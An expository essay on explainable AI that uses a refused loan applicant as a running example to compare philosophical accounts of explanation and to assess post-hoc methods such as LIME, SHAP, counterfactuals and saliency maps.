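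Miller also found that people select one or two causes of an event from what may be countless ones, and that various biases influence the choice. They also find explanations with fewer causes more believable. Probabilities are less useful than causes, so telling Dana that people with her record often default is unlikely to satisfy her unless the bank also says why they do. Finally, explanation is social. It is usually part of a conversation, in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes. If Dana knows that the missed payments counted against her, repeating this will not help.

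Miller concludes that finding and displaying the causes of a decision is not enough to explain it, because most laypeople could not interpret the display. If he is right, a list of feature weights from LIME or SHAP can at most help someone construct an explanation.

These findings concern the form of explanations, not their accuracy. A bank could give Dana a short, contrastive answer that is entirely false. Much of the evidence is about how people explain everyday events or one another's behaviour. In one experiment, eye tracking showed that people judging collisions between balls looked along the path a ball would have taken without the collision. This is good evidence that people consider alternatives when they judge causes, but it doesn't show whether a bank's explanation matches its model.

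Miller acknowledges that accuracy and persuasion can conflict. He writes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation could matter more than the true cause, and that a less likely explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. But Dana presumably wants the true cause, especially if she plans to challenge the decision.

### Whether neural networks are already explainable

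Miller treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that this usage has confused the debate. It claims that neural networks are already explainable, and that the difficulty is that people do not understand the explanations.

Erasmus and colleagues start from what makes something an explanation. On Hempel's account, an outcome is explained when it follows deductively from true premises that include a law. Replacing one law with a hundred detailed laws that jointly entail it makes the argument harder to understand, but the outcome still follows. Similarly, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. They conclude that added complexity never makes an outcome less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis.

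Four accounts of explanation can be applied to an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. To explain one classification deductively, a researcher would list the weights, the input values and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. A statistical explanation would cite the training procedure and the training images to show why the network is usually right. In tests, the network agreed with experts on 77 per cent of images across four categories. Salmon's account, based on causal processes, and the new mechanists' account, based on parts and activities, would both describe the signals passing between the network's units.

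Nobody could keep the full list of weights in mind, but Erasmus and colleagues do not think this makes a model unexplainable. Understanding something requires an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation they do not understand, as students often do. Whether they understand it depends on their abilities as well as on the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues therefore think the supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and understanding.

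Interpretation can be defined as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to explain fewer cases. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, *h*(*x*) = |*x*|, the simpler function *f*(*x*) = *x* explains every output for positive inputs. Another way is to approximate the original explanation, and LIME does both.

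Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that networks are already explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if it means only that something in the computer produced the output. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true account of what did. He makes three objections to the deductive version:

1. Nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well.
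2. The weights do not reveal how the inputs relate to the output, since the effect of one input depends on all the others.
3. A list of weights is not a law. Hempel excluded statements that only summarise particular facts, and the weights describe one artefact with one purpose.

The first objection is weak because the bank runs only one of the possible networks and can read its weights from a file. The second is mainly about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues already accept that the deduction is hard to understand. The third is more serious, but it depends on what a law is, and philosophers have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that biologists and economists explain events with generalisations that have exceptions or apply only narrowly. Some philosophers conclude that explanations do not need laws.

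Páez also rejects the causal accounts. Salmon's account is about physical processes, while a network passes numbers from one layer to the next. The circuits that do the calculation are physical, but a computer may use different ones each time it runs the program. He suggests Woodward's account would have been a more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues had set it aside, partly because Woodward expects explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they think has no bearing on whether something is explainable. But Woodward's account needs neither laws nor physical marks, and anyone with access to the network can carry out the interventions it requires. So Dana's refusal can have an explanation even if Páez is right about the other four accounts.

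Páez thinks the field should stop trying to define explanation and aim for understanding, which he treats as the practical ability to use what one knows about a model, for instance to predict its output when the input changes. He thinks simple surrogate models can give people this ability if the surrogates are "true enough" for the purpose. He also points out that surrogates, which are always partly wrong, do not fit well with the position of Erasmus and colleagues, who require explanations to be true. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter make a related objection to calling surrogates explanations.

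Páez's proposal has the advantage of being testable, but the results he cites only partly support it. He reports an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations on their own improved neither. These results give some support to his doubts about counterfactuals, but they do not show that a simple set of rules gives people the understanding he wants. He also cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

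### One output, the whole model and the world

Páez complains that the statistical explanation of the mammogram network changes the subject, because it explains why the network is usually right and not why it classified a particular image as it did. Philosophers call the thing that an explanation is about its explanandum. A question about Dana's loan could have at least three:

- **One output:** Why did the network estimate her risk at 32 per cent?
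- **The model's general behaviour:** How does the network treat missed payments across all applicants?
- **The world:** Why do people who miss payments default more often?

LIME and SHAP address one output at a time, while a global surrogate addresses the model's general behaviour. Páez adds that all four accounts in the dispute deal with single events, so they could not explain a whole model even if they could explain its individual outputs. This is less clear for Hempel and Oppenheim's account, which they also meant to cover general regularities, although they admitted they could not solve the problems this raised.

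Confusing the model with the world can be dangerous. A doctor could read an accurate explanation of Lipton's pneumonia model and wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients. Dana faces a similar problem if she tries to change the outcome. The bank can raise the income in her file without changing anything else, but she might have to change jobs to earn more. If the model also used applicants' time with their current employer, the move could count against her.

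Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that what counts as a good explanation in medicine depends on the task. Feature attribution may be enough when a doctor only needs to communicate a risk. They think a doctor needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism to justify a treatment. But either would have to describe the patient's body, since a true account of the model alone would not show that the treatment works.

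### Choosing a method for the question

A person who wants an explanation may not know which technique would provide it. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) describes a user's uncertainty as ω = (*x*, *y*, φ), where *x* is the model's input, *y* is its output, and φ is the gap in the user's understanding together with the reason for wanting to fill it. Only some techniques in the available set *E* can fill that gap, and these form the subset *E*\*(ω). The selection problem occurs when a user ends up with a technique outside *E*\*(ω).

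If Dana wants to know how to get the loan next time, a counterfactual would be useful. An engineer who suspects errors in the training data might learn more from past applications that resemble Dana's. If the engineer asked which entries had raised Dana's estimate the most, feature attribution would be the natural choice. Both Dana and the engineer could start by asking why the bank refused her, so the wording of a question does not always show which method to use.

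Vlases and Morrison argue that people ask questions in ordinary language, while most tools either make them choose a technique or offer only the one a developer chose. They add that users cannot reliably match their questions to techniques, but this premise has the least support. Their evidence is that other researchers had to compile a list of typical questions about AI systems, and that people using the list found some questions hard to tell apart. They leave a direct test to future work.

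They propose having a language model read the user's question and choose the technique. They show how such a system could work for medical images but do not report a test with users. Even a perfect choice would help only if a suitable technique existed, and *E*\*(ω) could be empty. If Dana asks why people who miss payments tend to default, she can't get the answer from feature weights or counterfactuals from the bank's model, because her question is about borrowers.

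## Explaining a model and explicating it

Suppose instead that Dana asks only about the bank's network. The bank could tell her that the network gives high risk estimates to nearly everyone who earns less than $30,000 and has missed at least two payments. This sums up how the network behaves. The bank could also tell her that her own estimate would have been 17 per cent if she had missed no payments, which shows that her estimate depended on her missed payments.

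To **explicate** a model, in this sense, is to restate more clearly what it does, without saying why it does it. To **explain** one of its outputs is to say why that output occurred by citing what it depended on. People can easily confuse the two. Dana might take the bank's summary to mean that the network checks for incomes below $30,000, when the network may contain no such threshold. *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a widespread expectation that XAI methods will give accurate information about a model's inner workings, but LIME does not examine those workings.

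### Other meanings of "explication"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, as when scientists replaced "warm" with a temperature in degrees. Someone who proposes an exact definition of interpretability is explicating in Carnap's sense, and may depart from ordinary usage if the new concept is more useful. Explicating a network, however, means describing something that already exists, and the description can be wrong. The word also resembles "explicability", the AI ethics principle that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone accountable for them.

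Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, gives the word another meaning and argues that people who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want any of four things. The examples from Dana's loan are illustrations.

| Yao's type | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic-explanation | The mechanisms in the model that contributed to one output | Which entries in Dana's application raised her estimate |
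| Expectation-explanation | General regularities in the model's behaviour | A guarantee that an extra missed payment never lowers an estimate |
| Explication-explanation | An output or explanation in a form that a particular person can understand | A screen on which Dana can change her income and see the new estimate |
| Role-explanation | An account of whether the model's use suits its social setting | Rules about when a loan officer must review a refusal |

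An explication-explanation succeeds if it helps its audience understand. If it does this by stating a true cause in plain words, it also explains the output. But Yao points out that a statement can improve someone's sense of understanding without being accurate, so accuracy needs a separate test. He warns that what people explicate must match the mechanisms that produced the output, and that an explication-explanation must therefore be based on an accurate diagnostic explanation.

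The 2018 critics made the point about explaining and explicating in different terms. Rudin objected that researchers usually use the word "explanation" for a second model that imitates the first. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter wrote in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that such imitations work more like scientific models than like the explanations philosophers and psychologists study.

### The argument and three test cases

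The charge against post-hoc methods can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Explaining an output means citing what it depended on in the system.
2. Many post-hoc methods restate a model's input-output behaviour in a simpler form.
3. A restatement of behaviour does not identify what the behaviour depended on.

If all three are true, these methods explicate models rather than explain their outputs. Three extreme cases help test this: a full printout of a network's weights, a table of all its outputs, and a perfect imitator.

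Suppose the bank gives Dana a printout of every weight in its network. This restates nothing in clearer terms, so it is not an explication. Whether it helps explain why the bank refused her is disputed. Erasmus and colleagues would say it does. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), denies that anyone could understand a specific decision by examining the weights and the training data, partly because developers use randomness in selecting data and training networks. But that randomness ends once the bank's network is trained. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives a better reason for doubt: so much detail hides what the person needs to know. To cite what an output depended on, one has to pick it out from everything else, and the printout does not do that.

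Now suppose the bank gives her **a table of all possible outputs**. If an application listed only income, in whole dollars up to $200,000, and between 0 and 12 missed payments, the table would have about 2.6 million rows. It would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly but show nothing about how the network works. By the third premise, it should not identify what her estimate depended on. Yet Dana could compare her row with the one for the same income and no missed payments, and see how far the estimate falls. The table contains this information, but a reader has to know which rows to compare.

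A perfect imitator gives the same outputs as the original by a different method. For example, one program multiplies two positive whole numbers, *a* and *b*, by adding up *a* copies of *b*. Another looks up squares in a stored list and calculates (*a* + *b*)²/4 − (*a* − *b*)²/4. For 3 and 4, the first program adds 4 + 4 + 4, and the second subtracts 1/4 from 49/4. Both get 12, and they agree on every other pair. Someone who had studied only the second program could predict every output of the first and still be wrong about how it produced any of them. Zerilli accepts that a person could simulate an agent well enough to predict what it will do and be no closer to understanding why.

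But this imitator reproduces one kind of dependence correctly. In both programs, raising *b* by 1 raises the output by *a*, because the programs agree on every possible input. A surrogate that had matched the bank's network only on past applicants would be less reliable. It might use postcodes where the network used incomes, and nobody would notice until someone on a low income applied from a rich district.

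### Objections to the three premises

The words "in the system" make the first premise ambiguous. If they mean that an explanation must cite internal steps, the premise is too strict. Páez gives the example of an alarm clock, which beeps both because a circuit has closed and because its owner set it for that time. Either can be a good answer to "Why did it beep?" On Woodward's account, showing how an output depends on an input explains the output, even if nobody has looked inside the network.

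Such explanations can be true and still leave out something important. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe how the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons were effective against scurvy. The British navy gave all sailors a daily ration from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice or kept it in copper tubes to preserve it, or had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy much less effective. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C as the active substance in 1933. Before then, a naval surgeon could truthfully have told a sailor that lemons cured him, but could not have predicted when they would stop working. An applicant who knows only that missed payments raised her estimate is in a similar position.

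The second premise is true of many surrogates, but some post-hoc methods do more than restate behaviour. Saliency maps use the network's weights, and LIME's repeated runs amount to a simple experiment on the model. Yao classes LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps as diagnostic because they identify the input features that affected an output. This classification conflicts with the argument, although he also recommends calling the methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people do not give them too much authority. He compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder, which gives investigators evidence about a crash but does not replace their report.

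Páez argues that someone who alters a model's inputs and watches the outputs can form only weakly supported generalisations, and that true counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. This is too strong for a question about one particular change. If the bank removes the missed payments from Dana's application and runs the network again, the new output answers the question, and nobody has to generalise. His objection is stronger against a surrogate, which extends the results of a limited number of runs to untried cases.

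Experiments can also show what a whole model relies on without showing how it works. Boge and Mosig describe neural networks that particle physicists trained to distinguish signals from background data. One group gave a network extra quantities derived from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. Another group removed the information about such quantities from the data, and performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to use that information on their own, but it does not show how they extracted or stored it.

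The third premise fails for some restatements. "The output is *a* times *b*" restates what the two multiplication programs do, but we can also use it to predict what would happen if either number changed. A restatement that remains correct when the inputs change therefore identifies how the output depends on them. However, no restatement of behaviour, however accurate, can distinguish the program that adds from the one that looks up squares.

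So the argument refutes the claim that a surrogate reveals a model's internal steps, but not the more modest claim that it shows which inputs mattered. The second claim depends on whether the surrogate still matches the model when the inputs change.

### Approximations as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter doubt that most surrogates match the original model well enough for the people who receive them. They compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large or very small scales when people need high precision. GPS satellites, for example, would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know where the laws fail, but a loan applicant who receives a few feature weights doesn't know where the surrogate fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues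 conclude that most available methods produce, at best, explanations that are reliable locally but misleading globally.

They borrow some terms from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. A model's **positive analogies** are the properties people know it shares with the thing it represents. Its **negative analogies** are the properties they know it does not share, and its **neutral analogies** are those they are unsure about.

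Multiplication again provides a small example. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, and fit a linear surrogate to it at the point where *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The output there is 2. A slight increase in *a* raises the output by the same amount, because *b* is 1, and a slight increase in *b* raises it by twice as much, because *a* is 2. The surrogate is therefore

*g*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + (*a* − 2) + 2(*b* − 1) = *a* + 2*b* − 2.

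| Input (*a*, *b*) | True output *ab* | Surrogate's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1.1) | 2.31 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| (10, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The surrogate is almost exactly right close to the original point, but at (−1, −1) it gets the sign wrong. In the last row it is exactly right even though *a* has moved a long way, because the difference between *f* and *g* is always (*a* − 2)(*b* − 1), which is zero whenever either input keeps its original value. Someone who checked the surrogate by changing one input at a time from the original point would never find a mistake.

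In Hesse's terms, the output and the slopes at (2, 1) are positive analogies. The surrogate adds its inputs while the original multiplies them, and this difference is a negative analogy for anyone who knows how the original works. For someone who has tested only points near (2, 1), the behaviour at (−1, −1) is a neutral analogy.

The surrogate's weights are also easy to misread. *b* seems to matter twice as much as *a*, but only because *a* happens to be 2. At the point (1, 2) the weights are reversed, and when *a* is 0, changing *b* has no effect. If missed payments count for more against people with low incomes, a linear account of Dana's refusal will have the same fault. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example from Miller. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will probably still believe it on hearing that it has three wings, since it may have lost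 one. If it has two wings, it may be a fly. It needs eight legs and no wings to be taken for a spider, so no single weight for legs or wings can capture how the person classifies it.

The designers of these methods also have to make choices that affect the result. LIME switches features off, but it is unclear how to switch off a salary, since every valid application must contain one. The method has to compare Dana's $28,000 with some other salary, and the choice can change the weights. In photographs, replacing regions with grey makes grey pixels seem to have no effect. Blurring the regions preserves their colours, so the network seems to ignore colour.

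Another choice is which cases to fit most closely, because a linear function usually cannot match them all. Three features that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but a linear function of them has only four adjustable numbers. LIME gives more weight to combinations near the original input. DeepLift, another attribution method, fits only the changes closest to the original, while SHAP averages over all the ways of switching a feature on. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that none of these is better in advance, so a user who sees only the final weights cannot tell how much they depend on the model and how much on the method.

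They think surrogates can still be useful. An expert who knows where an approximation is reliable can use it to answer many "what if" questions, which gives more information than an explanation of a single decision. They call such models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. They object that researchers give these models to people who do not know their limits, and that the field generally avoids testing those limits.

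For such people they prefer to calculate a counterfactual from the black box itself. One method they describe looks for a new input *c* by solving

arg min<sub>*c*</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*).

In Dana's case, *x* is her application, *f* is the bank's network and *T* is the estimate she needs. The first term penalises any gap between *f*(*c*) and *T*, and λ makes the penalty as severe as necessary. The second term, *d*, measures how far the new application, *c*, is from hers. The method runs the real network, not an approximation of it, but someone still has to define *d*. Either removing two missed payments or adding $17,000 of income would get Dana the loan, and the choice of *d* determines which counts as the smaller change.

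Páez objects that Mittelstadt and colleagues conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactuals. A contrastive explanation uses facts to explain why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a loan was refused instead of approved. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a situation that did not occur. Páez is right about the terms, but the two are closely connected on Woodward's account, where Dana's missed payments explain her refusal because she would have got the loan if she had not missed them.

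### Whether a false model can give understanding

Other philosophers accept the comparison with scientific models and draw the opposite conclusion. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the critics' case as what he calls the rationalization objection:

1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
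3. If both of these are true, the explanation model probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises. If an interpretable model matched the black box perfectly, he notes, nobody would need the black box. He rejects the third because scientific models often meet both conditions and still help people understand. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It belongs to a model in which molecules do not interact, although real molecules do. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. A student who learns the law still understands something new about gases.

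On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. He avoids the argument about explicating by defining causal patterns in Woodward's way, because a description of how outputs depend on inputs can then be explanatory even if it misdescribes the steps in between.

He finds three benefits of idealisation in both scientific models and LIME. The most obvious is simplicity. Another is that an idealisation can show what does not matter. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero, showing that a physicist can ignore them, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference.

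Finally, an idealisation can isolate one pattern among many. Vampire bats that fail to feed receive regurgitated blood from other bats, and biologists have explained this sharing with a game-theory model that assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove chance and scarcity, so the long-term benefit of returning favours becomes visible. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to an application and concentrates on the small ones that an applicant could plausibly make.

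The comparison is weakest on flagging. Fleisher says flagging works because the value is so obviously false that any competent user will recognise the modeller's intention. A physicist who sees the interaction between molecules set to zero knows not to take it literally. But if LIME gives "years at current address" a weight of zero, Dana has no way to tell whether the network ignores it, whether it matters only in combination with something else, or whether LIME dropped it to keep the list short.

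Fleisher acknowledges that a mistake can make a model simpler too, so these benefits are only signs that a model is a good idealisation. The model must also fit the evidence and make useful predictions. He concedes that LIME and SHAP can identify different features as important and that successful uses may be rare at present, but he claims that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc methods from giving understanding. This claim is compatible with much of what Mittelstadt and colleagues say, since they also think that approximations can explain when the recipient knows their limits.

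Páez had defended approximations three years earlier. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) counts his paper as pioneering work on the connection between philosophy and XAI. He compares surrogates to a subway map, which alters distances and tunnel routes but must have the correct lines, stations and intersections. He prefers understanding to explanation as a goal because explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, and he thinks a true explanation of an opaque model's decision is unattainable. He requires surrogates to be as faithful to the original as possible and their limitations to be fully disclosed.

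Páez applies this defence to surrogates for a whole model and criticises methods that only relate inputs to outputs, which he compares to trusting an oracle. However, researchers usually fit these surrogates to a black box's inputs and outputs too, whereas the makers of a subway map can inspect the tunnels. A decision tree fitted this way looks more like a mechanism than a list of weights does, but there may be no more evidence that the black box works like that.

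Zerilli's defence starts from how people explain decisions to each other. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. They do not ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as an agent that wants to win and knows the rules. Someone who does this can narrow 20 or 30 legal moves to a few likely ones without knowing anything about the computer's circuits.

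Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether a machine's decision was justified from an explanation that meets two conditions. It must describe the decision roughly in terms of beliefs and goals, which keeps it short and meaningful, and it must let people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. Otherwise, it can be highly idealised. For a network that scores prisoners for parole, the "beliefs" might include a rule that offenders over 21 whose offences exceed a certain seriousness are high-risk.

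Zerilli thinks such accounts should be at least as reliable as the reasons people give, partly because networks of this kind are too simple to have deceptive motives. But a separate method produces the accounts, and it can be wrong however simple the network is. His second condition guards against such errors only if someone tests the predictions on cases the method has not seen. Boge and Mosig similarly argue that XAI outputs can help scientists understand the world, but that researchers must make them testable, as they would any scientific explanation.

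### Classifications presented as explanations

An approximation could be accurate enough for all these purposes and still lack something an explanation needs. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), a paper on medical AI, Durán argues that people have long tended to interpret classifications as explanations and should keep the two separate. He holds that a genuine scientific explanation consists of the thing to be explained, the statements that explain it, and a relation that connects them.

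The charge could apply to a surrogate, such as a decision tree that the bank fits to its network. The tree might put Dana in a group of applicants with low incomes and missed payments and label the group "refuse". This classifies her application a second time, but it does not establish what connects the group to the label in the network.

Durán does not commit to one theory of explanation, and the strength of his charge depends on which explanatory relation one accepts. On Salmon's statistical account, belonging to a group with a high refusal rate could be part of an explanation. Woodward's account would require the bank to show that Dana's estimate would fall if she had the income or payment record of another group. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* reports McDonnell's suggestion that robust causal dependence makes an explanation more effective.

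### Sullivan's test for harmless falsehoods

Fleisher's defence leaves open how to tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This unfairly shifted blame from highways to farms, and the assumption was later removed. Both models contain falsehoods, but the interactions that the gas law ignores make almost no difference to the result at low pressure and high temperature, whereas the road limit affected what people wanted to know.

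Sullivan proposes evaluating XAI methods in stages. Researchers first decide what an explanation is for, and then choose and justify a way of simplifying that suits this purpose. They turn its ideals into rules that they can test, and finally check that users understand what they receive. She offers three possible rules for a black box *b* and an explanation model *e*:

- **Map:** the two models give the same output for every input, so *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for all *x*.
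- **Elimination:** removing any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged. If *X* is the full set of features and *I*<sub>*e*</sub> is the supposedly irrelevant set, then *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every *Y* within *I*<sub>*e*</sub>.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

A table of all outputs satisfies the map rule, and so does a perfect imitator. Sullivan notes that such agreement does not show whether an explanation has picked out the right features. Actual methods do not even satisfy the rule. In a comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often scored lower. The probabilistic version of the rule is easier to satisfy, but an applicant usually wants the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. An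 engineer looking for errors in a model may be content with a probable reason.

Elimination comes closer to checking what an output depended on. If an explanation treats the age of Dana's bank account as irrelevant, the bank can remove that feature and see whether it would still refuse her. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests for this directly. Elimination also shares a problem with LIME, because someone must choose a replacement value for each missing feature.

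The rule can also approve two conflicting explanations. An applicant's income may be so low, and his missed payments so many, that either alone would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that lists only his income as relevant passes, because the bank would refuse him even without the missed payments. One that lists only the missed payments likewise passes. Each would give him a false idea of what he has to change.

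Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP commonly fail as idealisations if their purpose is to identify causes. She bases this on a qualitative analysis and on other researchers' experiments, including some in which LIME and SHAP explanations hid the most important feature. She also finds problems with counterfactual explanations, which their defenders say cannot be false because they come from the black box itself. A method still has to select a few counterfactuals from many, and the selection can mislead.

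Her last stage concerns users, because a good approximation can still deceive someone who does not know it is an approximation. The ideal gas law succeeds partly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Tekkesinoglu (2026) likewise argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations can deceive without malice, when technical limitations combine with people's biases and an organisation's priorities. A bank that showed Dana a list of weights would have to tell her, at least, that they came from a simplified model and might not hold for an application very different from hers.

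## Whether a post-hoc explanation reports what the model computes

Suppose the bank gives Dana a list of weights from LIME with "missed payments" at the top, and warns her that the list comes from a simplified model. She may still want to know whether the network used her missed payments at all. She couldn't tell from the list, even if it looked convincing and the simplified model predicted the network's decisions well.

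### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often fail to say which one they are testing. The definitions below follow that paper.

- **Fidelity** is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's network on 90 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 90 per cent.
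- **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output.
- **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, as in Lipton's example of a second model that imitated human players' explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it to understand a risk score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can persuade people even when the model's output is wrong.

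Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model works and so can't check the explanation against it. Measuring how well people perform with the explanations does not test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would be less inclined to believe a classifier that seemed to rely on punctuation. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked. Such a system could have scored well on DARPA's user-based measures.

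Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests:

1. **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.** A faithful method should then give them the same explanation. The two multiplication programs are a counterexample, since they agree on every input but calculate differently.
2. **A model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.** An explanation should then stay much the same after a tiny change to the input that leaves the output alone.
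3. **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** Erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output. But it may change nothing, as with the applicant whose income and missed payments were each enough for a refusal.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them. A method that fails a test may be unfaithful, or the assumption behind the test may be false.

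### Rudin's objections

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) first argues that an explanation may not match the black box it describes. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Rudin argues that if people cannot tell whether an explanation is correct, they cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

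Anyone who can run both models on the same case can see whether they disagree, and can discard the explanation if they do. The harder problem is that an explanation may be wrong even where the models agree, so the 10 per cent of cases where they disagree is a minimum for the share of wrong explanations.

An explanation model can agree with the original model while using different features. Rudin points out that most models for predicting re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the available data, so a fairly accurate explanation model could yield the false explanation that someone "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin suggests that ProPublica's journalists may have made this mistake when they accused COMPAS of racial bias.

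In a hypothetical example, a model reads only the number of prior offences and flags anyone with three or more. Someone fits a surrogate to its outputs for 100 people and gets the rule "flag group A".

| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged by the model | Cases where the rule agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (50 people) | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Group B (50 people) | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 90 |

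The rule's fidelity is 90 per cent, but it relies on group membership, which the model never uses. According to the rule, the model flagged a man in group A with four prior offences because of his group. But the model would still flag him if the group in his file were changed, but not if his four offences were changed to two. Higher fidelity would not solve the problem. If the model had flagged everyone in group A and nobody in group B, the rule would match its output every time and still give the wrong reason.

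The rule is still useful to anyone investigating the model's effects, because it shows that the model flags most of one group and few of the other. Rudin's proposed "easy fix" is to call such outputs summaries of predictions, or trends, instead of explanations. The man in the example could correctly be told that the model flags most people in his group, but not that it flagged him because of his group.

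Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone who wants to hide that a model decides by race can make LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations of it. Such an explanation is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the model's owner has a reason to hide bias.

Rudin's remaining objection is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much to make sense. Her example is a saliency map for a photograph that a network wrongly labelled as a cat. The map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted region to arrive at that label. Researchers tend to publish maps only for correctly labelled images, where readers can fill in a sensible reason. Rudin thinks this creates false confidence in both the maps and the networks.

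### Saliency maps and randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They reasoned that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if destroying that learning leaves the map looking the same.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The **model randomisation test** replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and produces a new map at each stage. It also randomises single layers while leaving the others intact. The **data randomisation test** shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95 per cent of the false labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. The test then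 compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The networks ranged from small ones that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing to Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers compared maps by eye and with several statistics, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

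Simple gradient maps, introduced by Simonyan and colleagues, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses derivatives at the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed. The maps from these two methods hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

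Integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. With Inception v3, its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed that the randomisation had scrambled the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label. This happened almost at once, and the rank correlation that took signs into account fell to zero.

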